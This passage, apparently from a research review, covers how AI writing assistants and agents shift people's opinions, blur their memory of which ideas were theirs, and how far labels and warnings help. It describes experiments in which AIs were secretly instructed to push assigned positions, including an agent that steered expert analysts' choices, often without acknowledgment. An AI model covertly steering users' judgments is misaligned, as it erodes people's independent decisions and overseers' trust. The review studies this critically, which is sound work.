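Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The topics in the suggestions strongly predicted the topics in people's posts, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Some of that link probably arose because the tool based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so someone who mentioned cyberbullying was more likely to get a suggestion about it.

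### Attitudes to political issues

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) turned to more political topics in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. According to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 of them wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which offered about 24 words at a time. The researchers had programmed it to favour testing. A third had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

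In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal, depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes how, when a participant typed "In my view", the tool suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. This time the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they did not have to rely on participants remembering them.

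Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". Those who wrote with the biased tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without it. For someone who starts at 3 when the tool's position is 5, half a point is a quarter of the distance, or a weight on advice of 0.25. In the second experiment, people who used the tool moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group did not move.

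The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so the tool did more than pass on information. That doesn't prove that the act of writing made the difference, because people read the list once, before they started, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while they were deciding what to say. Also, about 30% of people with the tool in the first experiment accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too.

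Williams-Ceci names three possible mechanisms. People may adjust an opinion to match what they have written, so as not to feel inconsistent (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from what they wrote (self-perception). Or the tool's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards (biased scanning). Biased scanning is the easiest to reconcile with the results for people who accepted no suggestions, though the suggestions could also have influenced what those people typed themselves. The team did not design the experiments to determine which mechanism was responsible.

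About three-quarters of the people who used the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. As with Krügel's participants, some of these denials may have been correct, since an average shift of half a point could come from large shifts among a minority.

The second experiment also tested whether warnings help. The researchers told some people about the tool's bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the early warning to work because similar ones had worked against misinformation. With 1,097 people spread over four topics and several conditions, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably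 not one large enough to solve the problem.

One possible reason is that a warning about bias doesn't tell people how to correct for it. Someone who learns that the tool opposes the death penalty will find the Eighth Amendment argument about as good as before. She also can't tell how much the tool has changed her view, so she doesn't know how much to adjust it. The team now wonders whether warnings have to appear alongside the suggestions to have any effect.

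Nobody knows how long the shift lasts. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, and the effect could fade within days or build up with daily use. They also deliberately slanted the tool, so we can't infer from the half-point shift how autocomplete in an ordinary email program affects its users.

### Approving text that overstates one's view

An AI can change the opinion readers attribute to a writer without changing her own. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's full text, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They left it unchanged 77% of the time, and most of the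 edits they did make were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The AI versions made the writers' political opinions seem 4 to 5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and made the writers seem nearly 8 points more confident. Most writers did not want an AI to make them look more extreme. In a follow-up study, instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably reduce the effect.

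Another follow-up, with 669 writers, tested pop-up disclaimers, some of which said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw a disclaimer edited the AI's text, and preferred it to their own, about as often as writers who saw none. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people approve such text.

Even a writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate may miss the exaggeration in a particular paragraph, because she already knows what she means and may read her own moderate view into wording that a stranger finds strident. The AI version can also be closer to what a writer thinks than what she wrote herself, since people who write badly can understate a strong view.

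### How people work out where an idea came from

When the manager presses the tab key, she knows the sentence came from the software. Whether she still knows a week later depends on her source memory, which psychologists often explain with the *source monitoring framework* of Johnson and colleagues. *Monitoring what is real* describes the framework's central claim that memories carry no label showing where they came from. People infer the source from other features of the memory, such as what they saw or heard, where they were, and the thinking they did at the time. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude she heard it on the radio.

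Mental effort is an important cue to whether an idea was one's own. Memories of one's own ideas usually contain more traces of thinking and fewer sights and sounds than memories of things that came from outside, according to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*. These cues become less reliable when people aren't very attentive as the memory forms or when the possible sources are very similar, as *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes.

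A writer who edits AI text in place may later mistake it for her own. She may barely look at it before accepting it, and it resembles her own writing in almost every respect, since it appears in the same document and font, at the point where she was typing. It also lacks the face and voice that could help her remember a colleague's suggestion. Once she has changed a word or two, she will remember working on the sentence, and people normally take that kind of effort as a sign that an idea is theirs.

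### The AI memory gap

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember an AI's part in their own work. Each of 184 participants received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and gave five ideas for each in a few keywords. They copied the ideas from a chatbot in a sidebar for half of the problems and thought of their own for the other half. They then produced one sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot half of the time, so in some cases the idea came from the AI and the sentence from the participant, or the reverse.

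About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support, and how sure they were of each answer. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the follow-up would test their memory. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the four workflows.

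| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea's source named correctly | Sentence's source named correctly | Confidence about the idea's source (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

Zindulka and colleagues found that, compared with work done entirely without AI, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the participant supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence. These percentages are reductions in odds, not in the share of correct answers.

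Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Without AI, people answered correctly for 92.4% of ideas, so the odds were 92.4/7.6, or about 12.2 to 1. In one mixed workflow, the odds were 95% lower, at 0.61 to 1, which means people were right in 0.61/1.61, or 38%, of cases. In the other, the odds were 86% lower, at 1.7 to 1, which means people were right in 63% of cases (the table has 64% because the researchers rounded the 86%).

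When participants had put an AI idea into their own words, they claimed it as their own 62% of the time, which is worse than chance. This is a clear case of absorbed influence. The manager is in the same position if she takes a point from the AI summary and writes it up herself.

Participants also made mistakes in the AI's favour. When they had supplied the idea and the AI had written the sentence, they credited the AI with the idea 36% of the time. Both kinds of mistake could occur because people who can't remember where an idea came from assume it came from whoever wrote the sentence. That would also explain why participants did fairly well when the AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence. The test may have encouraged this assumption, because it showed participants the sentences but not the original keywords. In real work, though, people often have only the finished text to look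 at when someone asks where an idea came from.

The researchers used a statistical model to separate memory from guesswork. The results suggest that people truly remembered an idea's source for only 39% of the items they recognised. When they had to guess, they chose "on my own" 57% of the time.

At the end, participants also overestimated how many sources they had named correctly, by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. At 12%, someone with 50 correct answers would guess 56. They were much more overconfident about AI ideas that they had put into their own words. Their confidence there averaged 80 out of 100, but they were right only 38% of the time, and the answers they felt surer about were, if anything, slightly less likely to be correct. This is a problem for employers who ask staff weeks later what the AI contributed, and for any law that relies on people's memory to disclose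 AI-written text.

The experiment probably made confusion more likely than a single hiring decision would, since participants worked through 40 ideas in little more than an hour and kept switching between working with and without AI. They had no chat history and no software that recorded who contributed what. But the chatbot was in a separate panel, and participants had to copy text from it deliberately. The source monitoring framework predicts more mistakes when suggestions appear at the cursor, but Zindulka and colleagues did not test that.

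Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI, so he knows the seed of the idea is his. The results in the table show he has reason to keep those notes. When the AI had written up participants' own ideas, participants forgot or misjudged whose ideas they were more than a third of the time.

### The AI ghostwriter effect

People also fail to credit an AI when they know what it did. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had 30 people produce postcards from New York in four ways: writing one unaided, editing an AI draft, choosing among three AI drafts, and receiving a finished AI-written card. The participants then uploaded each card to a blog-style website with a blank author field. They tended to say that the AI-generated cards belonged to the AI, but for each of the three methods that involved AI, only six or seven of the 30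 mentioned it in the author field. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

In a second study, 96 people chose the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Each received a finished postcard that the researchers said an AI had written. This time 71 people credited the AI and 25 did not. Each also received a card supposedly written by a human ghostwriter named Sasha, and 79 credited a human for it.

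The paper treats the difference between 71 and 79 as strong evidence that people are less willing to credit an AI than a person, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports a value of 31.9 for McNemar's test, and those counts can't give a value above 8. People may well still credit humans more often.

Forgetting can't explain why participants left the AI out, because they named the author while uploading the card, and in the second study the researchers had just told them who wrote it. Some participants worried about how they would look. One wrote, "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered." Others saw the AI as a tool and pointed out that nobody credits Word or Google Docs. Someone who takes that view can leave the AI out of an *author* field in good faith, so not all of these omissions were attempts to hide something.

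A postcard about an imaginary trip doesn't involve much judgment, so these studies show how people credit AI text but not how it changes their minds. The cards also had no real recipients, and Draxler and colleagues suspect that people would be even less willing to name the AI if they had something personal at stake.

Listing AI as an option seems to have made a large difference. Among people who received a finished card, 7 out of 30 mentioned the AI when the field was blank, compared with 71 out of 96 when they could pick it from a list. The two studies used different participants, but an employer could still reasonably expect more honest answers from a form that lists AI as an option. Such a form would help less when people have come to think of the AI's ideas as their own. Zindulka's participants always chose between "with AI support" and "on my own", and they had no obvious reason to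 hide the AI's part, but they still answered "on my own" for most of the AI ideas they had put into their own words.

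## A randomised trial of professional analysts working with an AI agent

Most people in the experiments so far were members of the public doing tasks that need no training, such as rating a camera or writing a postcard. Professionals might be harder to influence in their own field. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with whether one thing causes another.

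### The task and the coin flips

Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's member farms have joined its subsidised advisory service, and the board has to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it. The board wants to see productivity rise by about 3–4%. Participants worked for about an hour on synthetic data with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code. They then submitted an estimate of the service's effect and a recommendation.

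According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a detailed but sensational Chinese account of the trial, the board never said what it meant by productivity. The analyst had to define it and make three other choices, each with two defensible options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists these options from Anthropic's diagram.

| Decision | Options | Why the choice can matter | Share who followed the agent's lean |
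|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Farms may grow more only because they spend more | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | Large farms may gain more or less than small ones | 90% |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | Farms that joined may have been better run already | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Farms that joined may be those with the most to gain | 81% |

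Difference-in-differences compares how much productivity changed on the enrolled farms after they joined with how much it changed on the other farms over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity directly and corrects for their known differences. Difference-in-differences gives a wrong estimate if productivity was already changing at different rates in the two groups, and levels adjustment does if the groups differ in ways that aren't recorded in the data.

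For each participant, separate coin flips determined which option the agent would favour on each of these decisions and on whether to extend or stop the service. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the assigned option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and allowed it to drop the position if the evidence clearly favoured the other option.

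Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people's decisions, but none suspected that coin flips had determined which side the agent took.

### What the analysts chose

The flip rate of 72 points across the four analytical decisions has a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German summary of the paper, reports that on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one, and the researchers suspect that many participants had no view at that point. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom offered alternatives unprompted, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

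In 38 of the 200 decisions, the analyst had stated a preference before the agent spoke. When the agent then argued for the other option, 60% switched, compared with 6% when it agreed with them, a flip rate of about 54 points. The overall rate was 72 points, so forming a view beforehand may have offered some protection, though 38 decisions are too few to be sure. It didn't remove the influence. One analyst read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote out a plan before involving the agent. The agent built the analysis, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

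This result doesn't necessarily mean the analysts were easy to persuade. Both options were defensible, and a person with no strong preference between two good options can reasonably take the one somebody has just argued for. The flip rate of 72 points shows how often the agent's lean settled the choice, but it doesn't show whether the analysts would have accepted a bad method.

Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately picked decisions that had no right answer. Research on overreliance usually counts how often people accept an AI's mistakes, which can't detect influence over a choice where neither option is a mistake. Going along with the agent on any one of these choices was probably harmless, but together the choices largely determined what the board would hear.

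### How earlier choices settled the recommendation

The agent's lean had a much weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. The paper estimates the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Together, the estimate and p-value are compatible with anything from roughly no effect to an effect of about 35 points, so the result does not show that the agent had no direct influence.

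The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it was even less certain (p = 0.110).

The board's threshold left analysts little to decide when they reached the recommendation. Suppose that farms that join the service start buying better seed and more fertiliser, which raises their yield per hectare by 6% and their operating costs by 4%. Their yield per dollar of operating costs then rises by only about 2%. An analyst whose agent favoured yield per hectare finds an effect of 6%, well above the threshold, and recommends extending the service. Another, whose agent favoured yield per operating cost, finds 2% and recommends stopping it. Neither agent has to argue about the recommendation, and both analysts can truthfully say that they based it on the effect they measured.

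These figures are invented, but 新智元 reports that each of the four choices in the trial could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations from the four earlier leans alone. Guessing the more common recommendation every time would have been right 61% of the time. Wright quotes Anthropic's post as saying that the company could "largely predict" a recommendation before the analyst had started work.

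The 82% covers only analysts who recommended extending or stopping the service. The published percentages imply that about a dozen others proposed a one-year pilot instead. For the remaining 38 or so, the coin flips predicted roughly 31 recommendations correctly, compared with 23 for the simple guess. A statistical model fitted to so few people can also look more accurate than it would be on new people. The general finding is easier to believe than the exact percentage, because the leans clearly changed the analysts' choices and those choices changed the estimates.

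Turner, a data scientist, worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls that its author barely considered. Checking the code and arithmetic won't reveal the problem, because both are correct, but rerunning the analysis with different choices would. Four choices with two options each make sixteen versions, and an agent can run them all with little effort. If nine support extending the service and seven support stopping it, the board should know that before it reads a recommendation based on one of them.

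### What the analysts said afterwards

Afterwards, without access to the chat, the analysts answered a survey that asked why they had picked one option over the other in each decision. Most recalled their choices correctly. When explaining them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and 新智元 reports that 35% called it mostly or entirely their own.

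The analysts also rated their confidence in the result on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it). Those who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

These answers don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence. The researchers hid the coin flip, but the agent made its arguments in plain view. The paper leaves open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along", and the survey can't settle the question. Much of the coverage nevertheless treats the answers as proof. KIberblick reported in its headline that the analysts followed the agent without noticing, and Wright calls the effect apparently unconscious. According to 新智元, the economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, compared it to subliminal manipulation.

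The 15% is the weakest evidence of unawareness. Analysts had to justify their choices in the survey, and people justify a choice by giving reasons for it rather than saying where the idea came from. An analyst explaining why she chose difference-in-differences will say that the enrolled farms may have been better run from the start. "The agent suggested it" would also be true, but it's a poor defence of a statistical method. By Newell and Shanks's criteria, the question isn't *relevant* as a test of awareness, because it is about the merits of the options rather than what influenced the analyst. Krügel and colleagues used a better question when they asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

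The 77% is hard to interpret because some overlap would happen without any borrowing. Textbooks on causal inference give the standard arguments for difference-in-differences, so an analyst who had never used the agent might well give the same ones. Measuring borrowing would require knowing how often analysts give these arguments without having heard them from the agent. Near-verbatim repetition is better evidence of borrowing than a shared argument.

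The 52% of analysts who rated the recommendation as more their own were judging the part of the work where the agent's direct influence was weakest. An analyst who compared her own estimate with the board's threshold had some grounds for calling the conclusion hers, even if the agent had shaped the estimate. The other 48% did not rate the recommendation as more their own. When a question mentioned the agent, many analysts gave it substantial credit, much as people in the ghostwriter experiments named the AI more often when it was a listed option.

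The influence probably took all three forms. The analyst who typed "let use you recomendation" clearly noticed it at the time. If that analyst did not mention the agent later, the influence was unreported, or absorbed if they had forgotten it within the hour. An analyst who carried on with the agent's first proposal may never have realised there was a choice to make, so the influence is more likely to have been unnoticed in that case.

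The distinction makes little difference to the Greenfields board. The board would read competent reasons from a qualified analyst who remembers the decisions accurately, and would usually see no sign that an agent had settled most of those decisions.

### Speed and serious flaws

The agent also seems to have improved the analyses in ways that are easy to check. Of the 61 people the researchers recruited, 11 did the task without the agent. 新智元 and IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, both say that 6 of those 11 analyses (55%) had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 (6%) made with the agent. According to 新智元, the reviewers did not know which analyses had involved AI. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

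With only 11 people in the group, a result of 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 23% and 83%. Even so, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The bigger problem is that the two groups were not randomly assigned. 新智元 says the 11 chose to work without the agent, so they may have differed from the others in skill, motivation or familiarity with the tools. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is another reason to want a randomised comparison before relying on these figures.

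If even part of the difference is real, a company that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would get more analyses with broken code. The agent is good at answering questions that have a right answer, such as whether a program accidentally drops half of the farms, but its influence is on questions that don't, such as whether the cooperative should care more about harvests or costs. IT之家 reports that people's trust in AI did not reliably predict how far they followed it, so seeing the agent write flawless code may not be what leads analysts to follow its judgment.

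### Whether expertise protects people

IT之家 reports that research experience, education and self-rated expertise also did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because everybody had passed a test of causal inference and 90% rated themselves as proficient or expert, so the trial mostly compared experts with other experts. With 50 participants, it could also easily have missed a moderate difference. KIberblick notes that just under a third had no more than two years' professional experience in analysis, so calling them "top experts", as some headlines did, is an exaggeration.

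The analysts were also new to the subject. Wright suggests that experienced farmers or board members might have been less willing to follow the agent. An agricultural economist, for example, may have firm reasons to prefer yield per operating cost, and the trial does not show that an agent could change her mind in a few sentences.

An older experiment tested experts in their own field. Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked estate agents and students to value a house and varied the listing price they saw. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes what appears to be this study and reports that the listing price influenced the agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as heavily as it influenced the students. The students admitted this influence, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the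 neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

Those denials are better evidence of unattributed influence than the Greenfields analysts' silence, because the agents rejected the listing price as a cause rather than just failing to mention it. The denials don't prove that the agents were unaware of its influence either, since estate agents, unlike students, have a professional reputation to defend. The agents' expertise clearly did give them respectable reasons to offer.

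Requarth's other examples are more mixed. When German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, the number they rolled influenced their choice. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, the six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid, though six is too few to support a general rule. When people solved law school admission questions with ChatGPT, those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

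The best recent evidence in favour of expertise comes from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026). Twenty professionals with varying experience of data science used the same agent on a hiring test from a large US company and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test as a result.

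This needn't contradict the Greenfields trial. Requarth distinguishes between noticing that a suggestion is wrong, which expertise helps with, and noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. Iqbal's experts were looking for invalid work, and some of the work was invalid. An equally careful expert at Greenfields would have examined the agent's proposal and correctly concluded that it was sound. Earlier experiments, with Yaniv's students and Logg, Minson and Moore's experts, found that more knowledgeable people give advice less weight, but the participants had made their own estimates before seeing any advice. Expertise probably protects people from bad suggestions, and perhaps from good ones when they already hold a view. There is little evidence that it protects them when they see a reasonable suggestion before thinking about the question.

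### When many teams use the same agent

The trial used one task with invented data and an agent instructed to favour one option. Most agents have no such instruction, and one that presented both options evenly would presumably have less influence, so the effect in everyday work may be smaller than 72 points. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis that suits their results, and late registration gives less assurance of that. This hardly matters for the flip rate, because no reasonable analysis would make an effect that large disappear, but it is a reason for more caution about the smaller effects.

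Even without instructions, an agent favours some options over others. The researchers ran one on the same task, and KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Coin flips spread the analysts across the options in the trial, but without them, as in ordinary use, nearly everyone's agent would favour the same ones.

As a rough estimate from the table, 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81 = 55% of analysts would make the same four choices when working with the agent. This assumes that they follow its usual preferences as often as its assigned ones, and that following it on one decision doesn't affect the next. If analysts worked alone and split evenly on every decision, about 6% would make any particular set of four choices. They wouldn't split evenly, because they share textbooks and habits, so the true difference is probably smaller.

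It is also unclear whether an agent's usual preferences influence people as strongly as assigned ones. They could have less effect, because the agent isn't instructed to argue for them. But unless it is told to raise a choice, the agent may just write the code for its preferred option. The analyst would then have no argument to evaluate and might not learn that an alternative existed.

Whole teams can then seem to agree independently, like the two managers who each gave a 6 after reading the same summary. If a government commissions ten teams to evaluate a policy and eight reach the same conclusion, it will take that as strong support, even if all ten used the same model. The paper warns that apparent consensus may then "reflect the model’s priors rather than independent judgment". A similar problem arises when a second analyst uses the same agent to review the first one's work. Herdağdelen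 and colleagues list AI safety research among the fields at risk, so an AI's preferences could affect studies of whether AI is safe.

When analysts work independently, their questionable choices differ and partly cancel out across studies. If one model makes a questionable choice for all the analysts, every study has the same bias, and adding more studies won't reveal it. The agent's usual choices might still be good, and consistency is useful because it makes results depend less on which analyst did the work.

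## Experiments on warnings, labels and naming the source

The analysts in the Greenfields trial knew that they were working with an AI, and most of them followed its lean anyway. This casts doubt on the popular remedy of telling people that AI is involved. An employer could add a line above the summary the manager reads that names the source ("An AI wrote this summary"), warns of error ("This summary may contain mistakes"), or warns of bias in a stated direction ("This tool underrates candidates who trained on the job"). Only the bias warning would show her which way to correct her rating, and experiments on the three treatments have had different results.

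### Naming the source

In the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, participants earned 50p for each point they reported. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who got no advice averaged 3.99, so some of them were already lying. AI-written advice to lie raised the average to 4.60 when the researchers did not disclose its source and to 4.62 when they said an AI had written it, increases of 15.3% and 15.8%.

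However, the researchers only partly hid the source, because they told the first group that there was a 50% chance the advice came from an AI. The margin of error is also wide enough that naming the AI could have removed up to 0.25 of a point, about 40% of the advice's effect.

People may have used the advice as an excuse, and may not have cared whether it came from a human or an AI. Among participants who knew the source, those who read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable than those who read advice to be honest (41 against 28 on a 100-point scale), and human and AI advisers had similar effects. Participants took most of the responsibility themselves with either adviser, averaging 28 with the AI and 27 with a human on a scale from 0 (I am fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is).

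In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed that effect by 0.1 of a point compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points, or 18% of the average effect.

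Only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label gave most readers new information, but it still made no difference. But the word "expert" in the label may have helped the AI, and a blunter label might have put more people off.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same in live conversation. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the content as AI-generated, similar to the notice that EU law now requires. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 13.1 points in that group and 12.6 in the group with no label. The label added little information, since at least 98% of each group realised that they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% wrongly remembered seeing one.

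Labels affect what people believe about images and headlines. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubt such headlines even when they are true or written by a human. A likely reason that labels matter more here than for arguments is that a picture is evidence of an event only if somebody was there to take it, and a headline gives no reasons, so people have to rely on the source. Readers of an argument can judge the argument itself. The manager's summary gives reasons, so a label on it would probably have little effect.

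Some studies do find that people give lower ratings to arguments attributed to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people's ratings of an argument's persuasiveness are a poor predictor of how much it changes their views. In *A moral Turing test* by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), participants agreed less with moral judgments that they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. However, participants had to guess the source, so some may have attributed judgments to the AI because they already disliked them.

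The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories among 554 people, and reduced it more when they thought they were talking to a human. Naming the source may therefore matter on some subjects, even though it made almost no difference in the large policy experiments.

### Warning that the AI may be wrong

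Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether people copy fewer of an AI's mistakes if they know that it makes them. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from tissue samples of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. For the first 60 samples, participants saw a simulated AI's recommendation above the picture. It was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours. The researchers then showed 25 more samples without the AI to see whether people would keep making its mistakes.

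The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its two versions.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
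| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. With the AI on, they made fewer than half as many of these errors as students who read nothing about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating an AI's error rate is better than stating its success rate. Their data don't establish this, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was well within the range of chance.

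Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy later gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, when the true figure was 17%), yet they had copied its mistakes most often. People can know roughly how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its answers are wrong. If the warning helped, it probably did so by making people examine each sample themselves.

A general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment, but in the third it barely reduced them while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still gave protection afterwards, because the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, and the warned group did not. But the warned group's error rate (15%) was midway between that of people who had never had the AI (6%) and that of the unwarned group (24%), and did not differ significantly from either. Warned groups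 made fewer errors in all three experiments, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

These were also good conditions for a warning, because the task was so easy that people without AI rarely got these samples wrong. Anyone who checked could see the AI's mistakes. At Greenfields, both options in each decision were defensible, so analysts warned about errors would have had no mistake to catch.

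### Warning of bias or an attempt to persuade

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned people about bias in a stated direction. Each of their 2,144 American participants talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the consensus view among economists.

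Before the chat, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data were skewed against their own party. A heavier version added details of political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other side. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 4 before and after the chat. Agreement fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the heavier one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% (margin of error 9–35%) and 28% (16–40%). The chatbot was significantly more persuasive after a vaguer message, which said that AI can be biased despite its makers' efforts, than after either warning.

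The transcripts suggest how the heavier warning worked. People who had read it wrote more and argued more, rather than giving up on the conversation.

In this experiment the chatbot defended the view of most experts, so the warned participants kept more of their misconceptions. The researchers also told Democrats that the model leaned right and Republicans that the same model leaned left. A warning can apparently weaken an AI's influence whether or not it describes the AI's bias correctly, so people could use warnings to discredit good advice.

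Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested warnings about persuasion in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A chatbot usually argued against the participant's position on a political issue. A short notice beforehand warned that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may select information to suit one side. On average, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference.

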